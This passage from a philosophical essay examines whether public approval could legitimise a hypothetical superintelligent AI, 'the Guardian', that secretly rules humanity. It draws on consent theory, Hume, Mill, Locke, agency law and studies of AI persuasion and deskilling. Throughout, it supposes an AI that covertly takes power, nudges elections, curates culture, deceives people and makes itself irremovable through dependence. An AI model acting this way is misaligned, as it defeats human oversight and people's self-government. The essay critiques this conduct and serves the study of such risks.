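
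### Consent caused by the interference

Philosophers who write about paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good, have faced a smaller version of the same difficulty. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, bases the justification of paternalism on people's actual consent, which can come afterwards. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter's conditions are met if the person later agrees to what was done, or would agree if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

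Taken alone, this would allow a paternalist to interfere with someone and then brainwash her into agreeing. According to *Autonomy and Paternalism* (Phipps-Morgan, 2012), Carter therefore requires that the interference not itself cause the consent. The interferer may not distort the person's desires or beliefs, or withhold relevant information, to get her agreement. An AI that rules in secret withholds such information for as long as its rule stays secret. A full confession would reveal the information, but any earlier distortion of people's desires or beliefs would remain.

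Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, thinks critics have dismissed the idea too quickly. On his account, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and people can do that after an event as well as before it. Brainwashing is no special problem for later consent, because it would spoil prior consent too. If somebody minded an intervention until a mad scientist changed her mind, her earlier opinion obviously carries more weight.

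But a child has no earlier opinion to consult, whether raised in a cult or by sensible parents. Chwang answers by distinguishing causes of consent that bypass a person's reasoning from causes that work through it, but he admits that he leaves the boundary "nebulous".

Most people alive in the Guardian's first year would have minded secret rule by a machine. After a century they are all dead, and the public, like the cult's children, has never held a contrary view to weigh against its present one. A curated culture also may not bypass reasoning. The neighbour with the edited schoolbooks reasoned soundly when she read them carefully, argued about them with her friends and drew a sensible conclusion, even though the Guardian had chosen the materials.

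Chwang also considers the complaint that consent may never arrive, because the person might be struck by lightning first. He replies that a reasonable expectation of consent may be all that matters, just as it may be enough for a surgeon to have good evidence that a patient agreed, even if the evidence is forged. This reply would help the Guardian, which can predict people's attitudes very accurately and could claim to have had their expected approval from the beginning. Gerald Dworkin, who first suggested the idea of later consent, described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see their wisdom. Many parents lose that wager, but a ruler that decides what its subjects will come to value can ensure that they approve.

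Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, rejects Chwang's view altogether. Sun imagines a surgeon who, while repairing a patient's broken nose, also does cosmetic work that the patient has clearly refused, correctly predicting that he will love the result. Sun says the surgeon still seriously wronged him, and that the same holds if he wakes up annoyed and stops minding after a few years. Sun's argument is about consent to what others do to our bodies, where the rules may be unusually strict. The patient had also refused, whereas nobody asked the Guardian's public. Still, it would be strange if a wrong could disappear because the victim stopped minding.

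### Being glad is not the same as having been right

The approval in these cases is suspect because of how it was obtained. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) shows that even reasonable approval based on accurate information can be a bad guide to whether an act was right.

People often decide what to do by imagining how they will feel about it later, but correctly predicting that you'll be glad you did something doesn't always mean you should do it. If I'll be glad I stayed in and finished my paper, it seems reasonable to conclude that I should stay in. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, and it wouldn't follow that she should have a baby at fourteen.

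She may fully accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer to have had her child. Harman explains this by the love she will come to feel for the child, which makes the preference reasonable afterwards but not beforehand, when there is nobody yet for her to love. Her case is a counterexample to the principle that you should already have any preference you expect to reasonably have later, provided you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because they are always judged by whether they are true, and the truth doesn't change. Whether a preference is reasonable also depends on the person's attachments, which do change.

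The girl would be glad either way, because if she waited, she would have a different child in her twenties and be glad about that. Harman agrees that this reveals a fault in the reasoning but denies that it is the only one. If it were, the girl could conclude that both choices were reasonable, when one of them is not.

A long covert rule would produce this kind of gladness on a vast scale. Small changes in who meets whom, and when, decide which children are born. After a century of nudged elections, averted wars and redirected careers, few if any of the people alive would have existed without the Guardian. A mother who loves her son has good reason not to wish away the history that led to him, including the Guardian's secret rule. But even if she is fully informed and has not been manipulated, her gladness is no evidence either way about whether the Guardian should have taken power, because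 mothers in a world without it would be just as glad of the sons they had instead.

Harman also discusses someone who is considering joining the army reserves. He is lazy, dislikes authority and is content to be that way. He knows that the army would make him tougher and more obedient, and that he would then value those traits. Many people would think his future approval is a good reason to enlist. Harman doesn't, although she concedes that the error is harder to see here. This is the closest of her cases to a ruler that changes what people value. The important difference is that the recruit changes himself, while the Guardian applies the same reasoning to other people's characters when it reasons that they will be glad of what it makes them.

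Gladness is sometimes useful evidence. Harman thinks the reasoning works when being glad is a sign that the choice really was the better one. The farmer relies on attachments that the Guardian's rule created when he says that he wouldn't change a day of the last century because it gave him his family, but not when he says that he prefers peace to invasion.

### Every generation is shaped by someone

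A serious objection is that nobody chooses the institutions that form them. A Dane who approves of Danish democracy went to schools that taught him to, and the Danish state ran most of those schools. If approval doesn't count when it comes from people their rulers have shaped, no government has ever had approval that counted. The objection also applies to the Guardian's critics, because institutions they didn't choose shaped their love of self-government too.

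People cannot form their values without any outside influence. Phipps-Morgan reports the philosopher Joel Feinberg's argument that a person must already have a rudimentary character before she can choose a new one. Newborns contribute almost nothing to what they become, but they contribute more as they grow, until the adult is the joint product of outside influences and her own earlier choices. For Feinberg, that is enough for self-determination, provided she can examine her convictions and change them for reasons of her own.

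But people are normally less trusting than the objection implies. When citizens who have only ever read one party's newspapers praise that party, outsiders discount the praise, even if they are sure it is sincere. People already discount approval more when the ruler had more control over what its subjects heard.

That control is the difference between the Dane and the Guardian's public. The Danish state helped educate him, but so did his grandmother, a foreign television channel, a teacher who voted for the opposition and a friend who thought all politicians were crooks. None of them controlled the others, and several would have been pleased if he had turned against the government. Lewis made a similar point about history, that each generation limits its predecessors' power by rebelling against what they handed down. The critic's attachment to self-government has also been open to challenge,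 because philosophers have attacked democracy since Plato and anyone can read them.

The objection succeeds against critics who would dismiss any approval the Guardian had influenced. If the Guardian tipped two referendums in a century and otherwise left schools, books and newspapers alone, its public's judgement is hardly more compromised than the Dane's. The more completely a party has shaped the people who judge it, the less their judgement is worth, but there is no exact point at which it becomes worthless.

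### Four tests for tainted approval

Four plausible candidates for a clearer test than "how completely" are whether the influence was hidden, whether rival views stayed available, whether people would still approve after learning what caused their approval, and whether the ruler used the influence to gain approval.

| Test | Ordinary schooling | Propaganda | A Guardian that curates culture |
|---|---|---|---|
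| Was the influence hidden? | Mostly not, since parents can read the syllabus | Often not | Yes, until disclosure |
| Did rival views stay available? | Usually, outside school if not in it | Not where one party controls the media | Perhaps in libraries, with few readers |
| Does approval survive learning its cause? | Usually | Sometimes | Perhaps, if the Guardian prepared people for the news |
| Did the influence aim at approval? | Partly, as in civics lessons | Yes | Only the Guardian knows |

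Secrecy is a bad sign because people can't resist or correct for an influence they don't know about. A reader who knows that the government owns a newspaper can allow for it. But plenty of propaganda is open about its source and can still work if people hear nothing else. Disclosure also doesn't repair much here, because people learn that someone curated their culture only after they have held their tastes and convictions for forty years.

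Asking whether people still approve of the Guardian after learning what caused their approval is the test closest to what Williams had in mind, since he pictured people questioning their own beliefs. The test is most useful when the answer is no. If support for the Guardian collapsed once people learned who had edited the schoolbooks, that support was plainly worth little. Continued support proves less, because people have to examine their values using those same values, and a thorough Guardian would also have shaped how they reacted to its confession. The most completely manipulated people would then be the most likely to pass. A devout cult member also passes easily, because he believes his parents taught him the truth out of love.

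The Guardian's aim in shaping people's values affects how much blame it deserves. A ruler that taught children to be gentle in order to prevent wars has behaved better than one that did so to prevent rebellion. But the children may be equally docile in both cases, which would make their approval equally weak evidence. Civics teachers try to instill loyalty to the constitution, yet few people think this invalidates every pupil's later support for it. A test based on the ruler's aim also depends on a motive that only the Guardian can report.

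The availability of rival views is the best of the four because it concerns whether people could have found out that they were wrong. It also explains why schooling is usually acceptable and state control of all the media isn't. But the standard for availability has to be demanding, because the Guardian could leave every anti-machine pamphlet in the library while making sure that only cranks defended such views. A view is available in the sense that matters when able people hold it, have an audience and could win. Even by this standard, a view may lack able defenders because it is a bad one, as with the flat earth. People under the Guardian would have to work out whether the case for human self-rule failed because it was weak or because the Guardian had undermined it, and the books they would need to do so might never have been written.

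People could check their values against the opinions of those who lived before the Guardian, which it could not have shaped. If almost everyone in the year before covert rule began would have been horrified by a practice that almost everyone now approves of, someone should ask what caused the change. This applies Chwang's thought about brainwashing to a whole society. Earlier opinion can't be a veto, because earlier generations were wrong about many things, and always following their judgment would have meant condemning the abolition of slavery. But most real moral changes left a trail of public argument, in which the losing side could say at the time why it disagreed. A change that everyone came to accept without argument would be more suspicious.

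### How far AI can shift opinion today

Research on existing AI supports only part of the assumption that the Guardian can shape people's values. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part. The researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, and measured how far people's agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

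Conversation with an AI persuaded people more than reading a static message an AI had written. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the instructions researchers gave them made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, made little difference. The configuration built for maximum persuasion moved opinion by about 16 points on average. Packing the conversation with information worked best, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Among some participants contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

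These are large effects for a short chat, but people's views on a policy are much easier to change than their values. Someone might change their mind about rail fares without caring any more or less about fairness. Over half the effect had faded within a month, when participants were hearing other views again. The Guardian would have decades and could influence those other views too, so the experiments may understate what it could do. They also show that a model can argue for almost any side. In a society with many competing AIs, this would tend to keep opinions changing.

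In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what those users write. Users and models may each mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them, for independent support. In the researchers' mathematical model, if people and the AI trust each other enough, the whole group can become confident of something false. They also ran simulations with language models in place of users. In records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out.

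That pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a new version can also attract different users or change what people use it for. The measure was variety in conversations with one family of chatbots over a fairly short period, and people who ask a chatbot similar things may still disagree about how to live. The mechanism is relevant to the Guardian because it can operate without anyone planning it. A Guardian that sincerely tried to follow human values could keep finding in people the values it had itself spread, and take the growing agreement as a sign that it was governing well.

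Neither study comes close to showing that an AI could fix a society's values permanently. The AI's influence would have to reach children as well as adults, last through changes in fashion and revivals of older ideas, and deal with people in each generation who dislike what their parents admired. A direct test would take several generations, and the researchers would have to stay outside the influence they were studying.

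## Dependence: when refusal is possible but ruinous

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume argues against the idea that people consent to their government by not moving abroad. A poor workman who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has about as much choice of country as a man carried onto a ship asleep has of ship, when he wakes far out at sea and can leave only by jumping into the ocean.

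Suppose the Guardian has left people's values alone and they have a working off-switch, so they have the power to shut it down and not just permission. But their water, medicine and food come from AI systems that they believed were separate from the Guardian and that turn out to be parts of it. No human knows how to run these systems. If people press the switch, many millions will die in the first winter. They vote, and 95% choose to keep the Guardian. Its defender can now say that nobody locked these people in, and that they considered the alternative and rejected it.

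### The desert and the fence

The defender is right that nobody would stop them. But the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti distinguishes being free to do something, which means that nothing prevents you, from doing it voluntarily. On her account, a choice is not voluntary if you make it because you have no acceptable alternative. Colburn (2008) retells her two examples in *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Daisy wants to leave her city and is free to go, but she stays because she would die in the desert around it, so her choice is not voluntary. Wendy is not free to leave her city, because nobody can get through the fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there and would stay anyway.

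Institutional lock-in resembles Wendy's fence, and dependence resembles Daisy's desert. Someone who checks only for fences will find nothing wrong with Daisy's city.

Whether a choice is voluntary depends largely on what counts as an acceptable alternative. Olsaretti wants an objective standard, probably well-being, because otherwise a man who thought only champagne fit to drink would be drinking it involuntarily. Colburn adds that the loss must be greater than one could reasonably expect a person to bear, and that an option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is far better. By these standards, a vote to keep the Guardian could be voluntary even if people would otherwise lose a great deal by going back to the hospitals and harvests their great-grandparents had, but not if the cities would have no water.

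Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what people believe. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe because a robber is pointing a gun at her. The gun is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she didn't act voluntarily because she thought she would die. Similarly, a Guardian that exaggerated the disaster would make people's votes involuntary, even if they could have managed without it. They would have trouble catching the exaggeration, since the Guardian knows far more than they do about the systems it runs.

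Olsaretti, in a reply also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepts Colburn's point about beliefs but not another of his amendments. Colburn thinks only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose welfare she treats as her own, can make a choice involuntary. On his view, a strong swimmer who rescues a drowning baby because it would be wrong not to still acts voluntarily. Olsaretti thinks the moral character of the options can matter too. They might disagree about a farmer who has her own well and would survive the collapse, but who votes for the Guardian because strangers would otherwise die. It seems odd to call her vote a free endorsement of the Guardian when her only reason was that she didn't want to kill anyone.

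Robert Nozick took a different view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that a choice between few options can still be voluntary if the people who narrowed the options had a right to do so. He imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and who agree about who is most desirable. The most popular man and woman marry, then the next pair, until the last man and the last woman must marry each other or stay single. Neither is pleased, but Nozick thought they choose voluntarily because everyone else acted within their rights.

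Olsaretti (2009), in *The free market, force and choice*, calls such rights-based definitions of voluntariness implausible, and Wysocki (2020), in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, also argues that rights alone can't define it. These definitions have the awkward implication that a burglar rightly imprisoned by a court stays in his cell voluntarily, since nobody wronged him by locking the door.

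Nozick's view helps the Guardian's defender only if the Guardian acted within its rights. If an asteroid ruined the farmland and left people needing the Guardian's food, nobody would have wronged them, and Nozick could call their vote voluntary. But if the Guardian deceived people for decades and thereby left them unable to cope alone, it wronged them, and their vote was not voluntary on either Nozick's view or Olsaretti's.

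### A vote that comes out the same either way

The vote has another defect, which doesn't depend on any theory of voluntariness. In the earlier numerical example, the Guardian had a 0.8 probability of being good, and the disclosure revealed whether it was. Suppose that removing it causes a loss of 35 instead of 2.

| | Keep the Guardian | Remove it | What an informed public does |
|---|---|---|---|
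| Good Guardian | +10 | −35 | Keeps it |
| Bad Guardian | −30 | −35 | Keeps it |

People who know they have a bad Guardian will still vote to keep it, because removing it would be worse. They would vote yes whether the Guardian was good or bad, so a historian who later learned only that they voted yes would still put the probability that it was good at (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8. When the loss from removal was only 2, the same public would have removed a bad Guardian, so a yes would have made the historian certain that theirs was good.

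The power to remove the Guardian also loses its value as removal becomes more harmful. If removal causes a loss of *c*, the power is worth 0.2 × (30 − *c*) when *c* is below 30 and nothing otherwise. It is worth 5.6 when *c* = 2, but only 2 when *c* = 20. When *c* = 35, people who can remove the Guardian have the same expected outcome as people who cannot.

A yes does show that the Guardian is better than ruin, because people would press the switch if its rule were worth −40. So dependent people keep some protection against atrocities, but in the terms of premise 2 they cannot reject a ruler that is merely bad for them. The more that removing their ruler would harm them, the worse the rule they will put up with.

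Real votes are also never unanimous. A few people would accept ruin to be rid of any master, and if more people voted no under a bad Guardian than under a good one, the size of the majority would be slight evidence of how good the Guardian was. The ballot could also ask whether people would keep the Guardian if removing it would do little harm. The answers would be useful, but only as an opinion poll. Answers to the first question alone don't distinguish contented voters from trapped ones. On Colburn's account, someone who would have kept the Guardian anyway votes voluntarily even though she has no acceptable alternative, but her ballot looks the same as Daisy's.

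### How people come to need a good ruler

Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that in an advanced country a good despotism is "more noxious than a bad one". Even if the despot has superhuman energy and provides good laws and honest officials, few people will think hard about public questions when their conclusions have no effect, or prepare for offices they will never hold. They lose the ability to govern and then the wish to, whereas a bad despot at least leaves people with the spirit to resist. Mill thought that the mild rule of Augustus had prepared the Romans for the cruel Tiberius, whom they might otherwise have overthrown.

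That is only one case, and we can't know what would have happened without Augustus. Elsewhere in the chapter, Mill relies on a Victorian stereotype of stagnant "Oriental" peoples, which is even weaker evidence. But his account of how people lose political ability is plausible even without the historical evidence.

Mill's argument applies less neatly to covert rule. His subjects know that their opinions don't count, whereas people under a hidden Guardian run for office, quarrel about budgets and believe that all of it matters. They may stay as energetic as any free people, which is a point in favour of secrecy. But they learn from false results. If a finance minister passes a reckless budget and the Guardian quietly prevents the crisis, she concludes that the budget was sound. After twenty years of this, she would still have no experience of preventing a crisis herself.

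Institutions also disappear when nobody seems to need them. A country that hasn't faced an invasion or an epidemic for ninety years will probably cut its army and close some of its laboratories. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process, "anticipatory disinvestment", in economies that adopt AI. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the human skill, which makes the machines necessary. Opting out gets harder as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they need lawyers to deal with the courts.

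*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which many AI systems do things better or more cheaply than people, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. This happens without a secret ruler or a plot. The paper argues that states have served their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. People would therefore come to need AI more while the institutions that rule them had less need for their work, taxes and military service. The Guardian needs nobody's taxes or labour, so people would have only its goodwill to rely on.

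*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. It is fair to question that assumption in a forecast, but the case of the Guardian doesn't depend on it, because the Guardian is superintelligent by hypothesis.

Disclosure could then deepen the dependence. Once the finance minister learns that the Guardian has been rescuing her budgets, she would be foolish not to consult it about the next one. The same goes for every other minister, and the more they consult it, the less practice they get at deciding for themselves.

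### What happens when the machine is switched off

Researchers have begun to test whether people who work with AI get worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the periods of about three months before and after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

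This much-discussed result is weaker than it looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way, and notes that a before-and-after comparison can't rule out seasonal changes, longer trends or a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues report that the centres did far more examinations in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. Lost skill alone also doesn't easily explain why doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had managed without it a few months earlier. Busier clinics, or patients with fewer growths to find, could explain both falls.

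A newer trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors did better with AI and were no worse after stopping than before they started, though some did so few examinations in the last phase that a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. If so, any loss of skill might be temporary.

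Some of what people lose by relying on AI may be the willingness to make an effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, one group practised fractions with a chatbot that had the answers, and then the researchers removed it without warning. This group solved 71% of the last three problems, against 77% for people who had practised alone. Within the chatbot group, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. People chose how to use the chatbot, though, so these two subgroups may have differed in other ways. A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget fractions, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly warns that experiments like these don't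 by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

The closest case to the Guardian's may be an older one that doesn't involve AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

The accountants had at least known the work once, but after a century of covert rule, almost nobody alive would have learned anything without the Guardian's help. A society can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, because nobody new learns it. Scientific American also reports a trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, and the others scored 67%. So the Norwegian result is encouraging for people who remove a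 Guardian after a year or two, but has little bearing on later generations who grew up under one.

### Rhode Island in 1788 and 1790

Most pressure to say yes is milder than the threat of a winter without food. Rhode Island held out against the new US Constitution for longer than any other state. CSAC's *Rhode Island Democracy Rejects the Constitution* (2021), from a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, reports that the state's voters rejected it by 2,714 to 238 in a referendum on 24 March 1788, the only direct popular vote held on the Constitution. Many supporters boycotted the vote. In Providence, which had about five hundred eligible voters, one man voted against and nobody voted in favour. The margin therefore exaggerates the opposition, but by the end of 1789 the legislature had also refused thirteen times to call a ratifying convention.

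Congress then set economic sanctions to begin on 15 January 1790. On 17 January, the legislature agreed to a convention by the governor's deciding vote, and the governor asked Congress to hold off the sanctions. The convention ratified the Constitution on 29 May. Brown University's *Rhode Island Ratifies the Constitution* gives the vote as 34 to 32.

CSAC's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) gives several reasons why Rhode Island consented to the Constitution, besides Congress's efforts to isolate it. The Country party, which ran the state, was paying off the state's war debt in paper money that had lost most of its value, and the Constitution banned state paper money. By September 1789 the debt was gone. That same month Congress proposed the amendments that became the Bill of Rights. The party's leaders also expected to lose power at home if people blamed them for whatever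 Congress did next.

The closeness of the vote suggests that staying out was costly but still an option. If the only alternative to ratification had been starvation, 32 of the 66 delegates would be unlikely to have voted against it. Rhode Island's yes is therefore some evidence of approval, as a yes to the Guardian would be if removing it cost 20 instead of 35. It is better evidence about the delegates than about the people who voted in the 1788 referendum, because the state never held a second one.

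Nozick would ask whether Congress was within its rights. A union may surely tax foreign goods, and Rhode Island had chosen to remain foreign. Seizing the state and dividing it among its neighbours, which some people openly discussed, would have been another matter. Unlike the Guardian's public, Rhode Islanders also had the advantage of having read the Constitution before it governed them, and they had lived outside the new union long enough to know something about what refusal was like.

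### States and power grids

The defender may say that if dependence makes approval worthless, then nobody's approval of anything important is worth much. A northern city that lost its electricity in January would be in serious trouble within days, yet its residents don't regard the power company as a master. Nobody could live safely without a government either.

These people depend on a service, though, not on a particular provider. A regulator can fine the power company, or transfer its cables to another firm, without cutting off the electricity. Voters who throw out a government still have courts and police the next morning. Because they need a government but not that particular one, a vote to keep it is some evidence that they approve of it. Nobody but the Guardian can run the water supply, so people can't replace it without losing the service. Dependence on the power company is also mutual,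 because the company needs its customers' money and its engineers' work.

The distinction isn't entirely sharp. Suppose a poor island's only port belongs to a foreign firm that employs everyone who knows how to run it. If the islanders vote to renew the firm's contract, their vote shows only that they need a port. Critics of late disclosure should accept that their argument applies to any provider people can't replace, and that some human institutions are uncomfortably close to irreplaceable.

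Hume offers the defender a bolder reply. He thought that almost every government began in conquest or usurpation, and that its subjects obeyed first from fear and later from habit. He called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation for government, but thought it so rare that government must also have another foundation. That was need, since society couldn't survive unless people obeyed someone. The Guardian could stop appealing to consent and say that people should obey it for the same reason.

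This is more honest than pointing to the vote, and it may give people a good reason to obey for now. But it would be just as good a reason to obey a bad Guardian worth −30 if the alternative were worth −35. It also doesn't make either Guardian accountable. And Hume was thinking of a need for government that no ruler had created.

### A need that the ruler created

Suppose one captain pulls a drowning man out of the sea, and another carries off a man asleep on the beach. A week later, in mid-ocean, the two passengers have the same options, and both should stay on board, regardless of who caused their situation. Similarly, whoever is to blame, removing the Guardian causes a loss of 35, and a vote to keep it is equally uninformative.

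The captains differ in how they may justify their command and in what they owe. The kidnapper can't justify his by saying that the man is surrounded by water, because he put him there. He also has to take the man home at his own expense, even if the voyage was going well. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility similarly bar a state from pleading necessity to excuse breaking an obligation if it contributed to the emergency.

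The defender may object that the Guardian never wanted people to need it. Suppose it quietly improved farming, and the world's population doubled. The old methods would now feed only half of these people. People still know how to use those methods, and their dependence is a by-product of something good. A Guardian that closed engineering schools to protect its position would seem more like the kidnapper than this one does.

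But a superintelligent ruler would almost certainly have foreseen such a dependence. Even if the Guardian didn't intend it, its secrecy kept people from protecting themselves. Hospitals buy generators because they know that the grid can fail, but people couldn't prepare to lose a ruler they didn't know they had. If people had known that their harvests relied on the Guardian, they might have kept larger reserves, trained their own plant breeders, or decided that the risk was worth taking.

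The AI could also have helped people in ways that left them more capable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment in which unrestricted AI help with mathematics made high-school students worse at working alone afterwards, while an AI tutor with built-in teaching support largely avoided the harm. Mill made a related demand of dictators, excusing temporary absolute power in an emergency only if they used all of it to remove whatever kept the nation from being free.

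By that standard, a Guardian that took over when removing it would have cost 2, and confessed when removing it would cost 35, cannot fairly cite the 35 in its own defence. A Guardian that found people already helpless after a war, and brought the cost down from 35 to 20, has a much better case, although people still can't easily do without it. People could check which of these happened without relying on the Guardian's word, by counting the engineers who had trained each year, the hospitals that had closed, and the towns that could still pump their own water.

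## When later approval can authorise an earlier act

People might be sincerely fond of the Guardian even if they would starve without it, could no longer end its rule, or grew up reading books it had chosen. The Guardian's defender can fairly ask why that fondness isn't enough to authorise what the Guardian did earlier, since parents and rescuers often act first and receive thanks later.

### The guest behind the locked door

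John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with a person he has been longing to see, and is then locked in. He wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke held that the man stays willingly but is not at liberty, because he couldn't leave if he wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* point out that the man also doesn't know he can't leave, since he was asleep when he was brought in.

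Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, also describes a prisoner whose chains are off and whose door is open, but who stays because the night is dark, the weather is bad or he has nowhere else to sleep. Locke calls this man "perfectly at liberty". Someone looking through the window of either room would see a man staying put, and couldn't tell whether he was free to leave.

Suppose the host now looks in, admits to locking the door, and asks whether that was all right. The guest sincerely approves, saying that he is having a wonderful evening. Approval is an attitude, and people can approve of anything, including events they had no part in. Ratification is different because it is an act that changes what people owe one another. If your neighbour sells your bicycle without asking and you say the sale can stand, the buyer now owns the bicycle and you lose the right to demand it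 back.

If the Guardian only wants people to think well of it, it needs only their approval, which they can give even if they can't refuse its rule. It needs ratification if it wants a right to go on ruling, or wants people to treat its past decisions as authorised. A ruler that asks "Did I do well?" is asking for approval, and it treats that approval as ratification if it then cites the answer as its reason for staying in office.

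The refusal test, under which a yes authorises an act only if people could have said no, faces an awkward counterexample. A patient reads the consent form, asks questions and signs. Unknown to her, the surgeon had already decided to operate whatever she said. That makes him dangerous, but most of us would say that she consented. If her yes counts even though a no would not have stopped him, defenders of the test need to explain why the public's yes does not count.

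One difference is that the patient thought the decision was hers, and made it. People who know that nothing depends on their answer can report how they feel, but they have nothing to decide. The Guardian could remove this difference by giving them a dummy off-switch and letting them vote not to press it. But the patient was deciding about an operation, and the surgeon's secret resolve didn't change the operation. People who vote on a ruler are deciding who has the last word, so whether the switch works is one of the most important facts they could have. If the Guardian hides this from them, they don't know what they are voting on.

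The defender can still make a weaker claim, that a locked-in public might be able to forgive the Guardian for the past. A man whose stolen boat has sunk can give up his claim to compensation from the thief, even though nobody can raise the boat. The public's forgiveness would mean less, because they could never have collected compensation. Forgiving the Guardian is also very different from giving it the right to keep ruling.

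### What the law of agents requires

Courts have had to decide for centuries when later approval counts, mostly in disputes about agents who exceeded their instructions. People with money at stake have tested the courts' answers thoroughly, though those answers aren't a theory of political authority. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal, the person an agent represents, ratifies an agent's unauthorised act by expressing agreement to be bound by it. DeMott was the chief drafter of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on the subject. According to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018), the Restatement gives a ratified act the same effect "as if" the agent had really had authority. Ratification therefore settles the consequences of the act without implying that the agent had permission at the time.

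A principal can ratify an act only if they know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, an instruction for American juries revised in 2025, requires a conscious and affirmative decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". For the Guardian's public, those events would include the deaths the Guardian allowed in order to stay hidden and the gentler options it rejected.

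The approval must also be for a specific act. In a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the insurer's cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that he hadn't clearly done so, because nothing in the papers he signed indicated that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement. A referendum on whether people approve of the Guardian has a similar defect. Voters might be glad that the Guardian spoiled a dangerous experiment and furious that it tipped an election, and a yes vote wouldn't show which of these acts they approved.

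Keeping a benefit doesn't always count as approval, either. In *Martin v. Hickman* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 1897), Martin sent a man named Clary to buy Hickman's interest in a house for $75. Martin took the house and soon sold it. About eighteen months later, he learned of Hickman's claim that Clary had also promised Martin would pay off a $147 note. The jury believed Hickman, but the court held that Martin hadn't ratified the promise. Although he had profited from the house, he no longer had it to give back when he heard about the promise.

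People who ate the Guardian's food for fifty years before learning where it came from are in Martin's position. Their conduct after the disclosure is harder to classify. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), someone who knows about an obligation and accepts its benefit has tacitly ratified it, so the Guardian might point out that people went on eating after they knew. DeMott reports a stricter rule from South Africa, where conduct counts as ratification only if no other reasonable interpretation fits, and hunger is another obvious reason to eat.

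Under French, Belgian and Dutch law, a principal need only be legally capable when ratifying, while English and Scots law also require capacity at the time of the original act. American law requires capacity only at ratification, but the principal must have existed when the act took place. After a century of covert rule, hardly any voter existed when it began. The defender can reply that a public continues to exist as its members change, as a company does when its shareholders change. That is reasonable, but it means that the people alive in the Guardian's first year belong to the same principal, and most of them would have refused to approve its rule.

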